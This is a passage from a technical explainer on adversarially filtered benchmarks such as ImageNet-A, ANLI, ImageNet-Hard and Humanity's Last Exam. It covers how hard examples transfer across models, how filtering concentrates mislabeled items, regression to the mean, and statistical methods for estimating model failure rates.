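| Same network design, LAION-2B data | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| Larger network (ViT-L/14), same data as the filter model | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| Larger network (ViT-L/14), DataComp-1B data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

All the CLIP models did worse on the hard group, so the difference isn't just a quirk of the filter model, though part of it probably is. Choosing the backgrounds with the highest and lowest scores for one model will pick up some differences that arose by luck, and these shouldn't repeat in other models. Two models with the same network design but different training data had drops about 80% as large as the filter model's. Among the other CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested, larger networks and networks trained on more carefully selected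 data generally had smaller drops. More data of the same kind didn't reliably reduce the drop.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet were less affected by the change of background than CLIP models, but CLIP models have the advantage on ImageNet-A. How robust each kind of model looks therefore depends partly on which kind was used to filter the data.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the drops, because animals may also look different in different places. A vulture in a tree, for example, has its wings folded, while one in the sky has them spread. This objection affects what CLIP's weakness should be called, but many CLIP models still share that weakness.

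Shared training data could explain why different networks make the same mistakes. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for visual patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard those that could be coincidences. The remaining patterns shifted models' outputs in predictable directions across different network designs, so models trained on the same pictures had learned the same misleading cues. If this is the usual cause, testing a second network trained on the same data is a weak check, because both may have the same flaw.

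### Eighteen filter models on four text datasets

For text, Phang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison by changing only the filter model. They used 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Each model filtered the validation sets of SNLI and MNLI, which test natural language inference, and of Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

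Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on a language model's representations and removes the examples they can answer. In their version, the classifiers learned only from the training set and were then used to filter the test questions. For most filter models, more than half of the test questions were easy enough to be removed in the first round. The researchers then tested all 18 models on each filtered set, using copies trained separately from those that did the filtering. They averaged the results over three rounds of fine-tuning and three runs of the filter.

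Stronger filter models generally produced sets on which every tested model scored lower. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model had filtered it. Guessing would give about 33%. Scores also fell on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but most stayed far above chance. The very weakest models were a partial exception, scoring slightly higher on three of the four datasets as the filter models became stronger. They may rely on crude rules that weak filter models also follow. A weak filter model would then keep the questions on which those rules fail, while a stronger one would answer some of those questions correctly and remove them.

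Every model's score fell, which is evidence that filtering finds more than the filter model's quirks. Questions that were hard to answer from the filter model's representations were usually hard for other models too. They may also have been hard for people, since stronger filter models kept more questions on which human annotators disagreed.

The rankings were much less stable than the scores. They changed with the filter model, even when Phang and colleagues ignored cases where a model was tested on a set it had filtered. On SNLI and MNLI, strong filter models greatly distorted the order. On the other two datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their order was inconsistent.

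Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. The filtered sets may favor some models unfairly, or the remaining questions may be so hard that most answers are close to guesses. After strong filtering, all the MNLI and SNLI scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Either way, someone who used such a set to choose the best model could easily choose the wrong one.

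A separate comparison does show a bias against particular models. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the set filtered by a copy of the same pre-trained model. Nearly all the models fell in rank, most by several places, and none rose. The tested and filtering copies were fine-tuned separately, so the extra failures must come from something they shared, most likely their pre-training. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model to measure how hard a filtered test is, and suggest that filtering with several different models might spread the penalty more evenly.

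### Transfer between ANLI's rounds

Adversarial NLI gives similarly mixed results for examples that people wrote. Its second and third rounds each used a group of RoBERTa models, and each group scored about 20% on its own round, well below the 33% expected from guessing. If the writers had found weaknesses specific to single models, the other models in the group should have answered most of the examples correctly. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses common to that class of model.

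Some of these weaknesses extended to BERT. A version trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 28.9% on the second round and 28.8% on the third, although nobody had used BERT to select those examples. Each test had at least 1,000 examples, so scores that far below the 33% expected from guessing are unlikely to be bad luck. Something in the writing must have led BERT to wrong answers too. RoBERTa, in turn, scored 47.6% on the first-round examples that BERT had got wrong, which is above chance but far below its score of about 91% on MNLI.

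Nie and colleagues later trained three models on the same combination of older data and all three ANLI rounds. They had not used the third model, XLNet, to collect any of those rounds.

| Model | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

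RoBERTa leads BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT, but by less than one point on each round written against RoBERTa. XLNet scores below RoBERTa on the first round and above it on the other two. This looks like the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for models used as filters, although the later rounds are also harder for all the models, which would itself narrow the gaps.

Phang and colleagues trained their models only on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on ANLI. On the first round, about half were at chance and the stronger ones were well above it. On the later rounds, most were at chance, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa was markedly below chance. They also tested the questions from *Beat the AI*. Scores tended to be lower on questions written against stronger models, even for models that no one had written against. Most of the difficulty in these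 datasets thus transfers to other models, though the examples are somewhat harder for the model they were written against.

### Examples that people also get wrong

None of these comparisons can show whether the transferred failures are blind spots or hard inputs, because that depends on whether people fail on them too. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compares people's errors with those of recent language models on questions that had been filtered against BERT years earlier. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct.

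This dataset had been filtered with BERT to keep the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart. Arthur took 160 of the questions and had 120 people answer 40 each, so about 30 people answered each question. Eight language models also answered them. Seven were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

People chose the recorded answer 78.8% of the time. They scored 84.6% on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right, but 48.7%, about the score expected from guessing, on questions that at least three quarters got wrong. After Arthur adjusted for question length, people's accuracy on a question correlated with the share of models that got it right at 0.67.

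The models' errors were therefore strongly correlated, and most weren't on questions that people find easy. A researcher who looked only at the models could have taken the questions that most of them missed for a shared blind spot. Arthur takes the overlap to mean that models and people find the same problems difficult, and argues that the models must be reasoning about the stories rather than recalling memorized answers. The overlap could also mean that some recorded answers are arguable or wrong. When people split evenly between two options, there may be no good reason to prefer the official one. People were also instructed to answer as quickly as they could while remaining accurate, so some of their errors may be due to haste.

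ImageNet-A differs in this respect, because graduate students picked out clear photographs by hand before anyone tested another model on them. This removed many of the intrinsically hard inputs, and it is the main reason to believe that the early classifiers' failures on the rest were blind spots. The selection also partly explains the estimate of 90% for human accuracy, since people had already judged that they could recognize these photographs.

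## Wrong labels and chance failures among the kept examples

An example can end up in a filtered set without showing a lasting weakness in the model. Its label may be wrong, or the model may have made a chance error that it wouldn't repeat if run again. Testing other models exposes many of the chance errors but not the wrong labels, because good models all tend to predict something other than the wrong label.

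### How a filter concentrates wrong labels

Suppose that 50 photographs in a pool of 1,000 have wrong labels. A classifier disagrees with 40 of those labels and also misidentifies 95 of the 950 correctly labeled photographs. The filter keeps all 135, and 40 of them, or 30%, have wrong labels, compared with 5% of the pool. Now suppose that a better classifier disagrees with the same 40 wrong labels but misidentifies only 19 of the correctly labeled photographs. Wrong labels then make up 40 of the 59 kept examples, or 68%, because the better classifier adds fewer real mistakes to the kept set.

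The same calculation works for any filter. Let π be the share of the candidate pool with wrong labels, c the share of those wrongly labeled items that the filter keeps, and f the yield. A pool of N items contains πN with wrong labels, and the filter keeps πcN of them. It keeps fN items in all. The share of kept examples with wrong labels is therefore

θ = πc/f.

In the first case above, π is 0.05, c is 0.8 and f is 0.135, which gives 30%. Filtering raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f, meaning that the filter keeps wrongly labeled items more often than items in general.

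*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applied this formula to ImageNet's validation set, whose 50,000 images two projects have relabeled. ReImageNet's annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object, while ReaL's annotators accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet, counting an original label as wrong if nothing in the picture belonged to that class, and found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong. ReaL gives 15.7%, and the two projects agree on 86% of the images, so even the corrected labels are somewhat uncertain.

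Guo collected 103 public classifiers and used them to simulate hundreds of filters. Some filters kept an image if one classifier got it wrong, while others required several classifiers to fail, or a classifier to fail on several crops of the image. The table compares a mild filter with a strict one. Its last two columns come from the formula.

| An image stays if | Yield | Kept images with wrong labels | Share of all wrongly labeled images kept | Share of all correctly labeled images kept |
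|---|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-50 gets it wrong | 23.5% | 28% | 58% | 19% |
| all 66 classifiers get it wrong | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

The mild filter keeps wrongly labeled images at about three times the rate of correctly labeled ones. The strict filter keeps fewer of both, but the ratio rises to about 12. Even the mild filter drops 42% of the wrongly labeled images, because ResNet-50 predicted the same wrong label that was recorded. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels probably learn some of the labeling mistakes.

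Only 11% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers miss are hard in the way that builders of hard tests intend, showing a single, correctly labeled object. Another 61% have wrong labels, and 26% have a correct label but show several labeled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. For 71% of the images, at least one classifier named something that was in the picture.

When Guo ran the classifiers on eight new random crops of each of these images, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. A wrong label also produces such persistent failure, so the result doesn't prove that the classifiers have a deep weakness.

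Guo also compared the strict filter with a standard method for finding wrong labels, which ranks images by classifiers' confidence in the recorded label. Among the same number of images with the lowest confidence, 58% had wrong labels, close to the filter's 61%, and the two selections shared 77% of their images. People who build hard tests are publishing the kind of images that people who clean datasets would correct or throw out.

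### Guo's curve and its failures

For most of the simulated filters, the yield alone was enough to predict the share of wrong labels fairly well. Each time the yield halved, the share rose by a factor of about 1.4. For filters that become stricter by requiring more classifiers to fail, the fitted curve is approximately

θ = 1.48 π f^(−0.42).

Guo fitted the curves with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, then tested the curves on filters made from 22 models trained on images paired with text, like CLIP, and from 14 models with very large training sets. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for each group. The curve also worked for the rule behind ImageNet-D, a set of AI-generated pictures that four models all got wrong. That rule kept 10.8% of ImageNet's validation images. The curve predicted that 41.5% of the kept images would have wrong labels, and 41.4% did.

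These tests all use the same 50,000 images, and the curve did worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels disagree with the most common answer from about 50 people. Yet about half of the 13 to 36 pictures kept by the strictest filters had wrong labels (seven of 13 in one case), far more than the curve predicts. CIFAR-10's classes are easy to tell apart, so the best classifiers make few real mistakes there, which leaves mostly wrong labels. The same effect appears with the better of the two classifiers in the invented example above.

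On ImageNetV2, the remake of ImageNet's test set, the curve correctly predicted that 27% of the images a single ResNet-50 got wrong would have wrong labels. For the 726 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, it predicted 46%, but the share was 67% according to a separate relabeling.

The curve's largest error was instead an overestimate, for the filtering rule behind ImageNet-A. Guo applied the rule to the 10,000 validation images in ImageNet-A's 200 classes, where 6.5% of the labels are wrong. With one ResNet-50 that could choose only among those classes, the yield was 2.3%. At that yield, the curve predicts that 60.4% of the kept images have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%.

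The limited choice of answers explains the difference. When Guo let the classifier choose among all 1,000 classes, the same rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, close to the prediction. The formula implies that limiting the choice to 200 classes reduced the fraction of all wrongly labeled images that passed the filter from about 30% to 8.5%, and the fraction of all correctly labeled images that passed from 5.3% to 1.9%. Because both fractions fell by roughly two thirds or a little more, the filter became much stricter but separated right labels from wrong ones about as well as before, so θ hardly changed.

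The formula θ = πc/f always holds, because it follows from counting items. The curve also relies on an assumption about how c changes as the yield falls, and how c changes varies with the images, the classifiers and the choice of answers. Someone with a new pool can expect strict filtering to raise the share of wrong labels, but has to check a sample of the kept examples, as Guo recommends, to find out by how much.

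This problem may also get worse as models improve. Among the 66 classifiers, wrong labels made up 18% of AlexNet's mistakes and 42% of the most accurate model's.

### Audits of ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

About half of ImageNet-Hard's images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could check them against ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 images with a clear verdict, 32% had no correct label among those ImageNet-Hard accepts. Taesiri and colleagues had already removed images whose labels their reviewers didn't accept, and they estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. They didn't explain how they made this estimate, so it can't be compared closely with the 32%.

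No relabeling exists for the other half, which is mostly sketches and photographs from a dataset called ObjectNet. A volunteer judged 200 of these images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer found 57 unclear and judged 41% of the rest to have wrong labels. The share was 66% for the ObjectNet photographs, but their labels come from how the photographs were taken, so some of those objects may simply be impossible to recognize.

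The same volunteer judged 200 images from ImageNet-A and found wrong labels on 14 of the 140 that were clear enough to decide, or 10%. The rate is 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole and 6.5% for the same 200 classes, both within the result's 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. Guo concludes that ImageNet-A has no measurable excess of wrong labels, but with so few images, the true share could be twice ImageNet's rate for those classes. If the 60 unclear images all had wrong labels too, the share would be 37% of all 200.

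Guo also had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, evaluate the labels. Both called the label wrong for only 4.0% of 600 ImageNet-A images, and they caught just one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found. They caught about two thirds of the wrong labels among the sketches and ObjectNet photographs, so an evaluator that works well on one filtered set can miss nearly all the wrong labels in another.

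Manual selection may explain why ImageNet-A has fewer wrong labels. Guo's simulation of its filter had no manual step and gave 24% wrong labels. The graduate students who made the final selection for the real set took only about 6% of the dragonfly photographs on their shortlist, so they would usually have left out a doubtful picture. The reviewers of ImageNet-Hard kept each image unless they objected to it, and 79% of the filter's output remained.

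This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by checking the photographs that the students passed over. The two sets also got their labels from different sources. Most of ImageNet-Hard's candidates already had ImageNet's labels, including its mistakes, while users of sites such as iNaturalist had labeled ImageNet-A's. We don't know how many of those users' labels were wrong before filtering. If only 2% were, then 10% in the finished set would be a fivefold increase, which a comparison with ImageNet's error rate would hide.

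Questions about pictures provide some further evidence that checking by people helps. In the VQA v2 dataset, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. In a large sample, 19% of the questions had disputed answers, compared with 66% of those that six models all got wrong. People wrote the questions in AdVQA to fool a model, but only 10.5% have disputed answers. Its builders had removed questions that annotators considered invalid, much as the checkers for Adversarial NLI threw out about half of the apparent errors in its later rounds.

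### The effect on scores

The wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard lower the scores of good models, but by less than you might expect from how many there are. On its ImageNet half, the best of the 103 models Guo tested scored 62.5%, and about half of its errors were on images with no correct label. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the old ones raised its score to 70.5%. That score is too high, because the old labels also give the model credit for naming things that aren't in the picture. Guo therefore scored it again on the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found. The score on these images rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model gained credit on 26% of its original errors but lost it on 13% of its original successes.

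The order of the models hardly changed either, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places. Comparisons between kinds of models changed more. With the original answers, models trained on images and text scored an average of 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than classifiers that were trained on ImageNet's labels and had the same ordinary accuracy. With corrected answers for the whole set, they scored 2.1 points higher. The reversal depends partly on corrections by the two language models. On the half that people had relabeled, the models trained on images and text still did worse, though the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

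A filtered set can still be hard after the wrong labels are removed. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that showed only the labeled object according to both relabelings. The 36 models not used in the filtering averaged 44% accuracy on these images, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the full validation set. The original filter had therefore found some real, shared weaknesses, although fewer than a tenth of the images it selected passed this strict check. Some of the rest were also correctly labeled and hard, but showed more than one object.

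### Wrong answers in medical questions and Humanity's Last Exam

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found a similar pattern in text. They gave 3,076 medical exam questions to twelve language models from six providers, and all twelve got the same 107 questions wrong. On 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same alternative answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a disability score, is enough on its own to measure how stroke patients fare. The recorded answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

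The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the recorded answers. It judged them wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), compared with 60 of 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. No doctor checked these verdicts, and Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models trained on overlapping text can share a mistake. The newer model may share it too. Still, a faulty answer key explains agreement on one particular alternative more easily than a question that is too hard, since models that were guessing would spread their answers over several options.

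Humanity's Last Exam used a strict filter on questions whose answers are very difficult to check. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature. Using AI and human reviewers, FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had answers that were misleading or contradicted published research. The organizers' own figure for the whole public set was 15.4%. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organizers hadn't required them to fully check the answers.

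This could happen even if the exam's contributors were careful. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 logged attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong recorded answer. When a question asks for a short exact answer, a model will hardly ever give the same wrong answer as the contributor, so nearly all 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. Reviewers would have to catch most of the wrong answers to bring the rate back down to 5%. The 5% is invented, and many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but the calculation shows how a modest error rate among contributors could turn into one like the rate FutureHouse found.

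*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it up to eight times, and a group of internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions, or 27%, without changes. If a question was faulty but fixable, two teams independently proposed repairs and the internal experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The experts couldn't settle whether the remaining 689 were valid, in some cases because they lacked the necessary knowledge or because specialists disagreed.

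Wrong answers account for only part of the 73%. Zhai and colleagues also recorded unclear wording, missing conditions, notation errors, faults in the explanations that accompany the answers, and questions whose answers they couldn't confirm. The effect on scores better shows how much the faults matter. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Part of that gain may come from using models in the checking, since a fault is easier to notice when several models agree on a different answer. Faults that matched the models' own mistakes would have been harder to find.

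In a smaller audit, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the recorded answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16, a share close to the organizers' own figure. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One requires the reader to assume a maximum number of stress cycles for a material, and the recorded answer uses ten million, although one million is equally standard. The 99 questions weren't a random sample, because the researchers chose text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and an exact answer.

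The audits define errors differently and cover different subjects, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. But they all found enough wrong answers in the key to limit what failures on the exam can show. These errors made little difference to scores when most models failed nearly every question. They matter more now that the best models answer most questions correctly, because faulty questions make up a growing share of the ones those models still get wrong.

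### Failures that don't repeat

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time, but chance during training affects which answers it gives, as with the retrained copies of BERT in *Beat the AI*.

A filter that runs a model once and keeps the questions it gets wrong can't separate questions the model nearly always fails from ones it failed by chance. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of failing each question in 90% of a pool, and a 60% chance of failing each question in the other 10%. On average, the filter will keep 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8% of the pool, and nearly a quarter of the kept questions will be ones the model fails only 2% of the time.

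The model failed every kept question by construction, but when someone runs it again, it will fail only about 47% of them. This is regression to the mean. When people select cases by an extreme result that was partly luck, the luck won't carry over to the next measurement, so the results will move back toward the average. Someone who didn't know this might think the model had improved.

Requiring several failures in a row reduces the effect. If a model fails a question with probability p on each independent try, the question has probability pᵏ of passing a filter that requires k failures. The expected failure rate of the kept questions on another try is the average of pᵏ⁺¹ over the pool divided by the average of pᵏ. For the pool above, this gives the following results.

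| Failures required | Yield | Kept questions that the model fails only 2% of the time | Failure rate on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 23% | 47% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1% | 59% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.03% | 60% |

Requiring a second failure removes nearly all of the easier questions that the model failed by chance, and requiring a third removes almost no more of them. The failure rate levels off at 60% because the model fails the harder questions 60% of the time, so more reruns would not raise it. The third run also discards some of the harder questions, which are exactly as hard as the ones it keeps. Only 22% of the harder questions remain after all three runs.

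Rerunning also increases the share of wrong labels in the kept set. Suppose that 1% of the questions in this pool have a wrong recorded answer, which the model never gives, and that the other 99% are divided as before. If the filter requires one failure, mislabeled questions make up 11% of the kept set. If it requires three, they make up 32%, because a chance failure is unlikely to happen three times but the model is marked wrong on a mislabeled question every time. Anyone who makes a filter stricter to remove chance failures therefore also has to check the recorded answers more carefully.

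The model's errors can help with that check. If a model gives varying wrong answers, or is sometimes right, the recorded answer may well be correct. If it gives the same alternative every time and other models do too, as with many of the medical questions, there is good reason to suspect the recorded answer. This is only a clue, since a firmly learned misconception would produce the same pattern.

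### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues used a lenient filter because they wanted to know how often models make mistakes on questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colors of certain letters in a neon sign.

To build Humanity's First Exam, the researchers wrote "seed" questions and ran five models on each one four times, in May and June 2026. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, the question was simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd. This left 321 seeds. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related questions, each family built from a seed.

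One error in 20 tries is little evidence of a lasting weakness. If each model fails a question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even a question that each model fails 1% of the time would pass the filter 18% of the time. A question can also pass because of a single weak model. If one of the five models fails it 30% of the time and the other four never do, it has a 76% chance of passing.

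As expected, then, the best models do well on the finished test. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models, and the top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries, the same five reached 100%, so they could solve questions from every family. This also suggests that few of the recorded answers are wrong, because a good model would rarely match a wrong answer even in four tries. Answers to easy questions are also easier to check than those in Humanity's Last Exam, since almost anyone can check, for example, how many mugs are steaming.

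The scores fell when the models had to be right consistently, both across repeated tries and across the related questions in a family. The top five then averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of a representative group of 12 models scored 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected even if errors fall at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time will then be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The stricter score therefore gives a better idea of what occasional errors mean for someone who needs every answer to be right, but it doesn't reveal a separate weakness.

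Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. A model may miscount the mugs on a particular try by chance, but how likely it is to do so appears to depend on the kind of question. Many failures on similar pictures can therefore show a weakness in how models handle images, even though one failure on one picture is poor evidence about that picture.

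## What the kept examples say about how often a model fails

A model that fails on one input in ten and a model that fails on one in a million will both score about 0% on a set of their own mistakes. To collect 7,500 mistakes, the number of images in ImageNet-A, researchers would have to run about 75,000 inputs through the first model and 7.5 billion through the second. The two finished sets could look much the same, so readers can tell the failure rates apart only if they know how many inputs were tested.

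### The dragonfly yield as a failure rate

The filter behind ImageNet-A kept 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or 11%. With a sample that large, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points either way. But the rate at which a ResNet-50 fails on dragonflies could still be far from 11%.

The labels came from iNaturalist's users, and some may be wrong. Let π be the share of the pool with wrong labels, c the share of those photographs that the filter keeps, and r the share of correctly labeled photographs that it keeps. The yield is then

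f = πc + (1 − π)r,

so r = (f − πc)/(1 − π). If 2% of the labels were wrong and the filter kept every one of those photographs, r would be 9.1%. Nobody knows the real value of π, so this correction can't be made precisely.

The filter's rule, however, lowered the yield. An ordinary error is one wrong answer about one view of a picture, but this filter kept a photograph only if two versions of ResNet-50 failed on all ten crops. Judged on a single crop, each version must have disagreed with the label at least 11% of the time, and probably much more often. The limited choice of classes also lowered the yield. In Guo's simulation on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the yield was 2.3% with the limited choice, a third of the yield with all 1,000 classes.

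Guo's 2.3% also shows how much the pool matters. The original rule was stricter than Guo's because a second classifier also had to fail, yet it kept nearly five times as large a share of the dragonfly images. Dragonflies may be harder to classify than the average class. iNaturalist users are also documenting wildlife, so they may upload photos of distant or half-hidden insects that nobody would choose to illustrate the word "dragonfly". The dragonfly yield is a reasonable guide to how often a model would fail in an app that identifies insects for naturalists, but not in one that sorts stock photographs.

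### ImageNetV2

Researchers can avoid the filter's distortions by collecting new inputs without looking at any model's answers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this to build ImageNetV2, which they describe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set, taking photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period and paying Mechanical Turk workers to pick those that matched each class. They collected 10,000 pictures, enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point if chance is the only source of error.

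Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures. The best one's failure rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%. The most recent models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning models on the same validation pictures had inflated the old scores, since the most recent models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidates.

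They had tried to prevent such a difference. For each picture, they measured the selection frequency, the share of workers who said that it showed the class. They then chose new pictures so that the selection frequencies in each class matched ImageNet's. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching itself had made the new set harder.

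Each measurement relied on about ten workers, so it was partly due to luck. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one selection for quality, while the Flickr candidates were of mixed quality. When a candidate and an ImageNet picture had the same high measured frequency, the candidate's was therefore more likely to be due to luck. This is regression to the mean again. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping every coin in two piles ten times, where one pile is fair and the other is rigged to always land heads. About one fair coin in 1,000 will also land heads all ten times, and those flips can't distinguish it from a rigged coin.

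In their simplified model, n workers judge each picture, and the new set is a mixture. A share n/(n + k) of it has ImageNet's distribution of true selection frequencies, and the rest has the distribution of the raw candidates. The constant k depends on how much the true frequencies vary. In their illustration k is 4, so ten workers per picture would leave 29% of the set no easier than unselected candidates, and 40 workers would leave 9%.

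Engstrom and colleagues showed pictures from both sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 two points ahead. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points either way. (Hendrycks and colleagues cite this result as "less than 3.6%", but the estimate is centered on 3.6.)

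Nobody had used a classifier's errors to choose these pictures, but the way the researchers handled workers' votes still changed the measured failure rate by about eight percentage points. Anyone reporting a failure rate should therefore describe how people cleaned the inputs as well as where the inputs came from.

### When a random sample contains no failures

Given a random sample of n inputs from a stated source, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures divided by n. If there were no failures, this gives zero, which is too optimistic. A better answer is an upper bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent inputs produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

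p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 tries without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If the rate were above the bound, the sample would have contained a failure more than 95% of the time.

The bound doesn't cover inputs from another source, and it assumes that someone would have noticed any failure in the sample. Establishing a very low rate also takes a lot of checking. To support a claim that a model fails less than once in a million responses, a developer would have to check three million responses and find no failures.

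### Weighted sampling

When failures are rare, researchers who check a random sample spend most of their effort confirming successes. A filter can reduce that wasted effort if they also check some of the inputs it rejects. For example, a filter might flag 2,000 of 100,000 inputs as likely failures, and people could then check a random sample of the flagged inputs and another of the rest.

| | Inputs | Checked | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
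|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 980 |

The estimated total is 1,580 failures, a rate of 1.58%. Ignoring the groups and dividing 65 failures by 700 checks would give 9.3%, nearly six times too high. Flagged inputs fail 30 times as often as the rest, but the flagged group is so small that 62% of the failures are outside it.

The same calculation can be done with weights. Each flagged input had a 1-in-10 chance of being checked, so each failure found among them counts as 10. Each of the other inputs had a 1-in-196 chance, so each failure counts as 196. The estimated total is 60 × 10 + 5 × 196 = 1,580 failures. A set such as ImageNet-A contains only flagged inputs. The others had no chance of being selected, so no weight can account for them. Kept examples therefore can't give a failure rate by themselves, however many there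 are.

The estimate also has a 95% margin of about 0.9 percentage points either way, barely narrower than a simple random sample of 700 would give. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the larger group, where 500 checks found five failures, so the next hundred checks should go there. Even if those 500 checks had found no failures, the 3/n bound would allow a rate of up to 0.6%, or 588 unflagged failures, almost as many as in the flagged group.

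### Active testing

Active testing gives every input its own chance of being selected. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate models when labels are expensive, estimating average loss instead of a failure rate. The loss on an input is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes count for more than less confident ones.

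Before anyone labels the inputs, a second model, called the surrogate, estimates how likely each label is for each input. The program then picks inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to the loss that the surrogate's estimates imply. Inputs on which the two models disagree are the most likely to be picked. People label the chosen inputs, and the final estimate is the average of the measured losses after the program multiplies each by the weight

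vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

N is the number of inputs in the pool, M is the number that people will label, m is the input's place in the order they are picked, and qₘ is the probability the program gave to picking it at that point. If every remaining input is equally likely to be picked, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), all the weights are 1, and the formula gives a plain average. An input that was less likely than that to be picked gets a weight above 1.

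Berrada and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a surrogate that is given a few labeled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the model under test. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter version. On tasks such as recognizing hate speech and judging the tone of financial news, the error in the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with the same number of randomly chosen labels.

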